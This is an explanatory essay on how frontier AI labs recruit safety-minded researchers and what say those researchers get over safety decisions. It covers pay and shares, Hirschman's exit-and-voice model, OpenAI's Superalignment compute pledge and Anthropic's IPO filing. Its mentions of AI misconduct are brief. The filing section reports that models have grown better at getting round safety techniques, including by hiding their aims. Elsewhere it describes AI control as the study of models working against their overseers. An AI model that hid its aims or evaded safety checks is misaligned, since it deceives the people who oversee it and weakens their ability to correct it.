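# Safety-minded hiring at AI labs and its effect on internal dissent

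## What is safety-minded hiring, and why would a lab want it?

Safety-minded hiring is the practice of recruiting people to frontier AI labs partly because they worry about the harm AI could do, or by appealing to that worry. Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. The worries range from terrorists misusing a model to systems slipping out of human control. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* complained that the leading companies are racing to make models more capable and autonomous while safety falls behind.

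A lab can select for this worry, attract people who have it, or both. Anthropic selects for it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that every applicant there has a "culture interview" about values, and that interviewers have asked how the applicant would feel if the company one day gave up AI for safety's sake and its stock fell to zero. One candidate said they had answered that this would be unwelcome, and had the impression that the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees told Mills that the stock question was a later addition to the interview. A lab attracts worried researchers without such a test whenever they choose it over another lab because of what they believe about its attitude to danger.

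The practice has roots in how the labs began. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and it added a profit-making arm in 2019. Dario Amodei, then its vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and 14 colleagues eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, writes that Anthropic's founders feared OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In remarks quoted by Contrary Research, Amodei more mildly described a group that trusted one another and believed larger models would also need alignment, the work of making a model's aims match those of the people responsible for it. In 2023 the labs began publishing safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers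 a lab tests for, what safeguards it will apply and who decides. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### The work and the pay

Safety staff do several kinds of work. Some study how people might keep control of models more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team on that problem, moved to Anthropic in May 2024 and named three subjects for his new job: scalable oversight (ways to check work that is too long or too hard for a person to check directly), weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor) and automated alignment research (getting AI to do part of the research itself). Other researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Others attack models before release to see whether they will give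 instructions for a weapon, or watch for customers who are trying to get them. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse, covering chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. The company said it already employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety.

Few people can do any of this work. An analyst of nuclear misuse needs first-hand knowledge of the field and the ability to think like someone trying to evade detection. A researcher on oversight needs roughly the same skill in machine learning as the people who built the models, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes people with that skill as in "extraordinarily short supply". Specialists in safety are scarcer still. In 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety at organisations known for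 it (a rough count, and probably low, since it misses academics who do similar work under another name). Universities could train more, but *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) points out that the labs are drawing away their professors and students.

The pay reflects the shortage. Anthropic's misuse analysts earn in the middle to upper $200,000s, and OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. For comparison, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives $320,000 to $405,000 for a senior software engineer at Anthropic. Curi puts packages for the most sought-after AI researchers in the 2025 bidding wars in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

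Much of the money in larger pay packages comes as shares that vest, meaning the employee gains ownership of them on a schedule. Suppose a lab grants 4,800 shares over four years. The employee owns none of them for the first twelve months, then gets 1,200, then 100 more each month. This is a common pattern in Silicon Valley, though labs' own schedules differ and elite researchers get better ones. Someone who leaves after a year and a half keeps 1,800 shares and forfeits 3,000, and this is generally true whether they resigned or the lab dismissed them. Even vested shares are hard to turn into cash while a company is private. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that employees may be able to sell the shares they have earned once the company goes public.

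### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for what unhappy members of an organisation can do come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by objecting, arguing or petitioning. Economists, who focused on markets, had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman wanted to know how the two interact.

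The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen harder to someone who might leave. But where leaving is easy, people leave without speaking up, and those who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organisation loses its best critics just when it needs them. Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. It doesn't require obedience, and a loyal member may well be the loudest critic. Hirschman also saw that exit is sometimes incomplete. Someone who quits an organisation whose output affects everybody still lives with the results, and may decide to stay and fight for that reason. A researcher who thinks AI could harm the whole world is in this position.

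*Taking Voice Seriously* examines two later treatments of Hirschman. In one, from 2017, the political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona N. Golder turned his scheme into a game. They wrote it about citizens and governments, but it also applies to a lab. Management makes a decision that an employee dislikes. The decision is worth 1 to the lab, and its reversal would be worth 1 to the employee. The employee's continued service is worth *L* to the lab. Objecting lowers the employee's payoff by *c*. Leaving is worth *E* to the employee, while staying and putting up with the decision is worth 0.

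If management ignores an objection, the employee will leave only if *E* > 0. Management can foresee this, so it gives way only when the employee would really leave (*E* > 0) and is worth more to the lab than the decision is (*L* > 1). When both conditions hold, the employee objects if 1 − *c* is greater than *E*, and otherwise leaves without objecting. When either condition fails, objecting achieves nothing and costs *c*, so the employee stays and keeps quiet if *E* is below 0, or leaves without objecting if it is above 0. Scarce researchers with offers from rivals have a high *E* and a high *L*, which ought to make them unusually effective objectors, though unvested shares lower *E*.

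The game treats voice only as a threat, so it leaves out persuasion. A researcher who has found a fault in a model may change a manager's mind without threatening anybody. The game also leaves out the role of official dissenter. Hirschman noticed that colleagues gave this role to US officials who doubted the Vietnam war but stayed in President Johnson's government. The officials got a hearing and a clear conscience, but everyone knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. A lab that hires people for their worries could unintentionally do the same to them.

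Voice at a lab can take the form of private objection, public dissent or whistleblowing. Private objections are raised only with managers. Leike said on resigning from OpenAI that the disagreement with its leadership over priorities had gone on for quite some time. Public dissent is visible to outsiders. The researcher Jacob Coxon combined exit with voice in 2026 by resigning from Anthropic and attacking its safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues publicly endorsed the criticism while still working there, which was voice without exit. Both private objection and public dissent by employees count as internal dissent. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In July 2024, for example, news emerged that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US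 financial markets, that OpenAI's staff agreements deterred employees from taking concerns to the authorities.

### Why a lab might want worried employees

The most obvious motive for safety-minded hiring is skill. People who fear what a model might do have often spent years studying the problem, so many of the qualified candidates for a job in scalable oversight are worried about AI. Lazzaro remarked that Leike's job at Anthropic sounded almost identical to his old one at OpenAI. If a lab wants only skill, it would gladly hire an equally capable candidate who wasn't worried.

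Worry may also be useful, because people who expect trouble look for it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. Staff who find a fault before release can prevent some of this harm if they speak up and somebody listens. There is some evidence that Anthropic selects for people who speak up. *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes interviewers testing whether candidates can challenge the company and giving heavy credit for a well-argued challenge. But an interview is a fairly safe place to do so, and success there is little evidence of how managers would receive the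 same challenge a year later.

Safety-minded hiring can also help a lab's reputation with customers, governments, investors and recruits. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that theirs was "a deeply values-driven organization", a claim that is easier to believe when well-known critics of reckless AI development work there. Amodei has also tried to use recruitment to put pressure on competitors. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that Amodei asks recruits to give the rivals their reasons: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". He presumably hopes that the rival will improve its conduct to stop losing people, though it could just improve its publicity instead.

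Labs also need to retain the people they recruit, and money has limits as a way to do this. Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, but vested shares that they can sell make it easier to leave, and Anthropic's stock market flotation made hundreds of millionaires. Employees with enough money to retire need another reason to keep working. Amodei has reportedly worried that the financial incentives make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission, and the company's filing lists the loss of key staff among its risks. At OpenAI, an investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. 虎嗅 reports that 80% of Anthropic's staff stay at least two years, the best figure among its peers, but a fast-rising share price would also give employees a reason to stay until their shares vest.

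Finally, a lab's leaders may hire safety-minded people to help bind the company to its stated aims, in case they or their successors are later tempted to drop them. This motive is the hardest to see from outside. Anthropic has some formal arrangements with the same purpose. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Employees get a class of share that has no economic value but lets them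 vote on "certain limited matters".

Under that last provision, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees' convictions have a small formal role in governing the company, and it matters whether Anthropic hires people who would refuse to go along. But the same votes could help the founders remove a restraint. Hiring also binds a company informally, because a lab full of people who joined for safety's sake will suffer if it is seen abandoning safety. Since that harm depends on what people see, a lab that relies on such employees has a reason to look as though it keeps its commitments as well as a reason to keep them.

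### What a lab might be promising

A lab could recruit worried researchers for any of these reasons without having to promise them anything. Three claims about what labs offer these recruits are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a reputation for safety attracts staff. Supporting it only requires evidence that recruits chose the lab partly for its attitude to safety. Leike's move is consistent with this. 虎嗅 also relays a finding that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than in the other direction, although pay and prospects could explain much of that. The claim could be true even of a lab that had never mentioned influence to recruits.

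That labs advertise influence over safety is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it has to come from the lab, in a job advertisement, an interview or a public statement that tells recruits they will help shape how it handles danger. "Influence" can mean different things here. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Such work may shape how the model behaves, which is a form of influence over safety, but it does not necessarily give the person doing it any say in whether Anthropic trains or releases a more dangerous model.

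The strongest claim is that labs promise to act on concerns that staff raise. Such a promise requires someone who must receive the concern, a duty to investigate or answer it, and some consequence if nobody does. A promise of resources is different, and labs can break that too. Lazzaro recalls earlier reporting in Fortune that OpenAI never gave the superalignment team the resources it had promised. A habit of open debate isn't a promise to act either, since managers can hear every objection and act on none. Even a lab that fully kept its promise to act on concerns could investigate one, disagree with it and carry on.

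## Do labs recruit researchers by promising them a say over safety?

Labs do offer recruits influence over safety, usually by giving them safety work. OpenAI once went further and pledged a large amount of computing power to a safety team. Promises that managers will act on the concerns recruits later raise are much harder to find.

### Reputation and moves between labs

A reputation for safety could attract researchers without any promise. The best-known figures on staff moves come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. In 2025 it found that eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Retention differed less, with Anthropic keeping 80% of its staff for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. DeepMind, a division of Google, kept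 people almost as well even though, unlike Anthropic, it has never made safety its reason for existing.

The flow figures also depend on how large the labs are and how fast they are growing. Suppose OpenAI has 3,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000, and in one year 24 move from OpenAI to Anthropic and 3 move the other way. Eight times as many people moved to Anthropic as to OpenAI, but an engineer at OpenAI was only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic (0.8% against 0.3%). A lab that is growing quickly will also draw people from everywhere, whatever they think of its values.

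Money alone could explain much of the movement of researchers to Anthropic. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) put the company's value at $60 billion in January 2025. In 2026, Fore wrote about a stock market listing that might value it at $2 trillion, about 33 times as much. Some of that growth came from selling new shares, so an early recruit's shares would have gained less than this, but the gain would still have been much larger than most salaries. Engineers who moved in 2024 couldn't have known how well the shares would do, but they could have hoped for a large gain.

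Comparing safety researchers with other engineers of similar seniority would help separate safety from pay as a motive, since both groups would gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price. If safety researchers moved to Anthropic at a much higher rate than the others, the share price could not explain the difference. Even then, they might have moved for better colleagues or more computing power, not because they trusted the leadership. SignalFire's ratios cover engineers in general, so they can't support this comparison.

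Anthropic's IPO may provide a better test. The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of departures on the day the shares began trading. Once employees can sell their shares, whether they stay or leave will reveal more about what else keeps them there. That will take a while, because companies usually bar staff from selling for some months after an IPO, and many employees will still have unvested shares.

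Individual cases are better evidence of motive, though there are few of them. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its reputation on safety. Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do alignment research. Both men later resigned. Their accounts support the claim that a lab's reputation attracts researchers, but both could be true even if the labs promised them nothing.

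Some of a lab's reputation for safety comes from outsiders. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, kept recommending jobs at Anthropic after the company's critics objected, although at least one defender says the charity mostly lists safety-related roles. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who is worried about AI, thinks being able to point to "aligned" backers may have helped Anthropic recruit at first, but says he isn't sure. Such endorsements come from people who don't run the lab and can't make commitments on its behalf.

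The technology writer White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who gives a less flattering account of what attracts researchers. The commentator thinks Anthropic offers them the chance to create a "machine god" along with "the mantle of being the sort of person who cares about the dangers". If this is right, the company can give recruits interesting work and a flattering picture of themselves without giving them a say in anything. The commentator presents this as an interpretation of Anthropic's success, without evidence from recruits. It does not easily explain why some people quit when they stop believing in that picture, though it could still be true of many who stay.

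### Openness as a recruiting tool

OpenAI's early emails contain unusually direct evidence that a lab's leaders thought about how an ideal, in this case openness, would affect recruitment. When OpenAI started, its founders talked of sharing their research with the world, and many people took the name as a promise to do so.

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research, emailed Elon Musk and the other leaders about an article on the danger of sharing everything. The article considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves extremely fast once it passes some threshold. Sutskever summarised the worry that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all the science would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Internal Tech Emails, a site that collects such messages, reproduces the email.

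He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added, though, that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI (2024) published the correspondence while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. The main text of its page quotes Sutskever up to his remark about not sharing the science, followed by an ellipsis and Musk's reply, "Yup". It omits the words about recruitment that come next. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes them in full from the copies of the emails that OpenAI posted.

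The founders saw recruitment as urgent. In another early email that OpenAI published, the writer urged colleagues to find the best people in the world and "do whatever it takes to bring them on board". The writer also wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent" would take notice.

None of this shows that OpenAI promised anyone a say over safety. Openness was a policy about publishing, and Sutskever expected to abandon it because of a concern about safety. But the email shows a leader treating a public ideal as useful for hiring while privately expecting the company to give it up. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of OpenAI's openness could not have known that. The same could be true of any ideal a lab advertises, and recruits can only guard against this by asking what would make the lab abandon the ideal.

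### Jobs that come with influence

In the 2021 message announcing the company, Anthropic directed readers to its careers page if they wanted to "help us combine safety research with scaling ML models". Scaling ML models means making machine learning models larger and training them with more computing power, so applicants could tell from the invitation that Anthropic would build bigger models itself and not only study those of others.

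Anthropic's advertisements for research jobs have for years mentioned frequent discussions to make sure the company is pursuing the most valuable work. Applicants could reasonably take this as an invitation to argue, especially after an interview that rewards a well-made challenge. But these discussions are about which research to do, and the advertisements don't offer researchers a part in deciding whether to release a model or train a more powerful one.

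OpenAI came closer to promising a say over safety in December 2025, when it advertised for a head of preparedness. The new hire would lead testing of whether models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The duties included ensuring that test results informed launch decisions and revising the company's safety framework as new risks appeared. This is good evidence that labs advertise influence over safety decisions as well as research. But the post was for one executive, who would inform launch decisions rather than make them. A junior researcher on the same team would have had to persuade the head of preparedness, who would then have had to persuade the people who decide on launches.

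Well-known hires get more influence than job advertisements offer most applicants. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, had co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on dangers from AI, and had served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Mathews and Goldman report that his title was "member of technical staff", which labs give to many researchers and engineers, but that he reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and worked on the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A spokesperson said he would also work on safety planning for highly advanced systems.

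Karnofsky therefore had a real chance to influence the rules under which Anthropic builds its models. But he was an unusual recruit. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Few other researchers can expect their job to bring them so close to the company's leaders, so his role is poor evidence of what Anthropic offers recruits in general.

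Influence over a framework does not guarantee a stricter one. In February 2026, about a year after Karnofsky arrived, Anthropic replaced its commitments to pause training with more flexible "public goals", according to *Anthropic has solved alignment*. Whatever Karnofsky's part in the change, a person hired for their worries can come to think a commitment is unwise, while a colleague hired for the same worries may have joined because of it. Both have a say over safety in some sense, but they disagree about whether to keep the commitment.

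Most recruits will have to rely on informal influence. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay about his move to Anthropic described advocating internally for things that would be "commercially costly to Anthropic". Other employees have talked about meetings and online channels where Dario Amodei answered probing questions from staff. These accounts suggest that people at Anthropic can object to its plans and get a hearing. But they concern what happens after someone has joined. An employer can allow argument without having promised it as a condition of the job, in which case it can also stop allowing it without breaking a promise.

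### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's clearest promise to safety researchers concerned computing power. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said that over those four years it would put 20% of the computing power it had secured to date toward this problem.

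OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. It invited researchers and engineers to apply, and told machine learning experts that they could help even if they had never worked on alignment. The pledge gave them a practical reason to believe this, because alignment researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which takes large numbers of specialised chips. A guaranteed supply would have let the team pursue its research even when other parts of OpenAI wanted the same chips for products.

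The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. People often described it as "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power", which suggests an amount that would have grown with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team was due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If OpenAI later used 200 units a year, the team's 5 would be 2.5% of the total. The pledge also set no annual schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team little at first and still claimed that it meant to catch up later.

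Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team still did not get what it expected. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that its computing budget never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources were anonymous, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the figures, but their account fits what Leike said publicly that month.

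Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Lazzaro quotes his complaint that safety at OpenAI "has taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had lasted less than a year. By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team.

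OpenAI had therefore made Superalignment recruits a fairly specific promise of resources, but it had not promised them a say over safety. The team could ask for chips, but the executives who had made the pledge also decided how to interpret it, and OpenAI had not named anyone to whom the team could appeal. The deadline for the pledge was four years away, and the team would no longer exist by then to complain if OpenAI missed it. The team's two leaders could protest internally or resign, and Leike did both.

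When he resigned, OpenAI lost a leading researcher to its closest rival, along with some of its standing among people who share his worries. Lazzaro argued at the time that the series of departures showed that talented people would leave if they thought their employer was on a dangerous path, and that engineers might also avoid a reckless lab for fear of being blamed for what it built. Competition for staff can thus hurt a lab that breaks its promises, but it enforces them rather weakly, because the lab suffers only after the harm is done, and only if people find out. The same competition was also part of why OpenAI wanted those chips for products.

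### Promises that the lab would hold back

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a different kind of promise. They allege that its leaders told early investors and prospective employees that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. By their account, Anthropic would build powerful models for its research but release one to the public only after a competitor had released something as good, which would give rivals less reason to speed up.

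After hearing Anthropic's leaders speak, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of keeping up with the best models but giving the public access only to the second-best. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting the same impression from a long conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022. Investors' recollections are better documented than recruits'. Critics say that prospective employees heard the promise too, but they have not produced a job offer or a message to a candidate that contains it.

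Anthropic's early conduct fit this understanding. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had, by its own account, narrowed. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. It has regularly presented later models the same way, and critics complain that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

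Several employees have replied that there was no such commitment. They say that holding back was a strategic priority for a time, and that listeners mistook it for a lasting policy. One employee, who joined Anthropic in 2021, responded to a broader attack on the company by saying that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong. The employee said they had detailed views, based partly on non-public information, and would have resigned and spoken out years ago if they had agreed with the critics.

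These replies deserve some weight, since the employees know things about Anthropic that its critics don't. But people who felt deceived by the company were more likely to leave, so those who remain don't fairly represent everyone who heard the leaders' assurances. The employees' description is also compatible with the critics' main complaint. Amodei may have described a current plan that his listeners took as a commitment. He may equally have meant a commitment and changed his mind as the competition grew, or have chosen words that would reassure people without binding the company. The public evidence does not settle which of these happened. One critic who had discussed this with employees argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, given how much money and support depended on it.

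A spoken assurance about strategy gives an employee no written commitment to cite when the strategy changes. The employee and the manager may sincerely remember the conversation differently, one as a promise and the other as a forecast.

Labs have also put promises of restraint in writing. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that if AI proved extremely hard to make safe, its role would be to gather evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm". In a slightly less pessimistic case, it might work towards "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic said it would act on the assumption that the situation might be this bad until it had good evidence to the contrary.

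These statements could persuade a worried researcher to join, but they leave the lab to judge whether a rival is close enough or the evidence is bad enough. Critics quote Amodei as saying in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that there would be no way to control the technology. If they have quoted him fairly, a researcher at Anthropic who already found the evidence alarming would have had to change the chief executive's mind before the promise took effect.

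People can easily confuse promises of restraint with promises of influence, because both appeal to the same recruits. A lab that promises restraint is telling recruits how it will act, and they may conclude that they won't need much power of their own, which leaves them little recourse if the lab changes course. A cautious recruit would do better to ask who can change the policy and whether employees will hear about a change before it happens.

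### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's filing to go public is useful evidence because the company wrote it under different pressures from a job advertisement. The State of AI observes that Anthropic had for years been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, as part of its brand. In a prospectus, the company describes its risks to people deciding whether to buy the shares, and it is legally liable if it misleads them.

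Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". The company also gave some fairly specific reasons for worry. It disclosed that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline as a result. This supports the view that Anthropic employs people with such worries, but acknowledging their worries does not commit the company to acting on them.

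Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab listens to scarce researchers partly because it can't easily replace them. If models take over more of the work, a researcher's threat to resign may have less influence on managers, even as the remaining staff become more important as a check on the models.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, because it wants investors to see it as normal. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow its development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. This is in tension with Anthropic's interview question about giving up AI for safety's sake, though a company may want staff who would accept such a sacrifice without expecting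 to make one. An applicant who treats the question as a statement of the company's plans is reading too much into it.

The filing does contain a binding statement of purpose. Anthropic must balance financial interests against its public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, however, only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Courts also give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance. If managers ignored a safety researcher's serious concern, the researcher therefore could not sue to enforce the balance as an employee, but might be able to as a stockholder with enough shares.

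## What do safety-minded researchers expect to change by joining?

Researchers who publicly explain why they joined a lab tend to hope that they will do better research, shape how a model behaves, or learn how a frontier lab works from the inside. These hopes are more modest than expecting a say over the lab's biggest decisions. Joe Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger both published their reasons for joining Anthropic, and neither wrote that he would be able to stop the company from training or releasing a dangerous model. They are not typical recruits. Both were already well known in AI safety and were writing for readers who might disapprove, which gave them a reason to claim little. Carlsmith also showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

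### Why Carlsmith and Hubinger joined

Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He believes that no lab has an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined Anthropic anyway in November 2025, because he thought it might be the best way for him to help and because he wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about.

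Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave. He acknowledges that most of the danger may lie elsewhere, because a rule against taking over the world is easy to write and the hard part may be getting the model to obey it. But he argues that a model could follow its instructions and still cause a catastrophe, much as King Midas got exactly what he had asked for. He also expects the specification's content to affect efforts to make models obey it, and to matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

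Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading lab can share credible evidence of danger, set an example for its rivals and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. But in a footnote he says he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do them when they would seriously hurt its business. This is a large exception, because those are the cases where a worried employee would most want influence. He also wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

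Hubinger joined Anthropic at the start of 2023 after three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He thought that being closer to current models would improve both his theoretical and his experimental work. He wrote that Anthropic's work on making models more capable "absolutely has negative externalities", such as more competition between labs. He accepted this because he was pessimistic enough about AI to favour risky bets, including building leading models to study them and to gain leverage over other labs.

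Hubinger now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose responsibilities include finding where the company may be making mistakes about safety. His 2023 announcement didn't mention such a role, so a recruit's influence can grow well beyond what they expected. He has asked outsiders to tell him what Anthropic should do differently, but he warned that he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether their suggestions changed the company's plans.

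Greg Colbourn, a critic of the labs, commented that Carlsmith's essay read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He thought Carlsmith was straining to defend a job he knew to be wrong. Another commenter, Richard Chappell, answered that Carlsmith disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections were. Chappell is right that a person can list objections without finding them decisive. Colbourn also complained that Carlsmith argued at length that a person may do good inside a harmful organisation, but didn't compare this with working against it, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. That complaint is harder to answer. Carlsmith had said that he would not explain how he weighed his alternatives, so readers can't tell from the essay whether joining was the better choice.

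### Shares and freedom to speak

Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company on what he could say in public. The company must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He said that losing the ability to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. These are generous terms for an employee, but Anthropic keeps a veto over what he writes about his own work on Claude, the subject on which he would have the most to reveal.

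A commenter objected to Carlsmith accepting shares, arguing that a person who evaluates a model's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that more training would be unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about his role. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He would also try to live in a way that left him comfortable if he quit or the shares lost their value.

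Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict, because an employee with no interest in personal wealth could still have a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. According to an Anthropic employee who joined the discussion, the company matches share donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half their holding, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. If an early employee donates shares worth $1 million, charities get $4 million, but they get only $2 million if the share price halves first.

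Another commenter saw one advantage in holding shares. An employee who calls for an expensive safety measure may be more persuasive if colleagues know the employee will lose money too. Outsiders would still have reason to prefer a judge with no stake in the result.

### What influence would require

Recruits and their advisers describe four ways to have influence at a lab: doing safety research, shaping the safety framework, persuading colleagues, and being present when the lab makes a dangerous decision. The best-known general advice is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the charity last revised substantially in August 2024. Presenting the revision, Koehler (2024) explained that events of the previous year had made the charity more concerned about these jobs. The charity had originally written in its summary that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce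 risks, but changed this to "some roles" in the revision.

80,000 Hours still ranks some jobs in safety research, safety policy and information security among the most valuable anywhere. It recommends avoiding most other jobs at frontier labs unless the applicant strongly trusts the lab's leaders. It says that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there". The charity discloses that its largest funder is an organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic, so it is not a disinterested adviser. But that connection would more easily explain advice that was too favourable to the labs than this warning.

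**Research** is the most straightforward way to contribute. A researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team wrote that labs offer unreleased models, plenty of computing power and a short route from an idea to its use. Outsiders have to hope that someone at the lab will read their work and act on it. An insider's research only helps, though, if the lab uses it or allows its publication, and if it reduces danger by more than it speeds up the development of dangerous models. It should also be work that nobody else would soon have done. The same researcher warned that most recruits will advance an existing programme and that the promising programmes mostly began outside the labs. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers.

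**Shaping a safety framework** could affect several labs. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 framework influenced those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published later. A recruit would need a job that involves drafting the rules, and the lab would have to keep those rules even when they become a burden. Carlsmith points out that a lab can weaken its framework while following its own amendment procedure. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause training a few months after he wrote this, so a recruit who helps write a strict rule can't count on it lasting.

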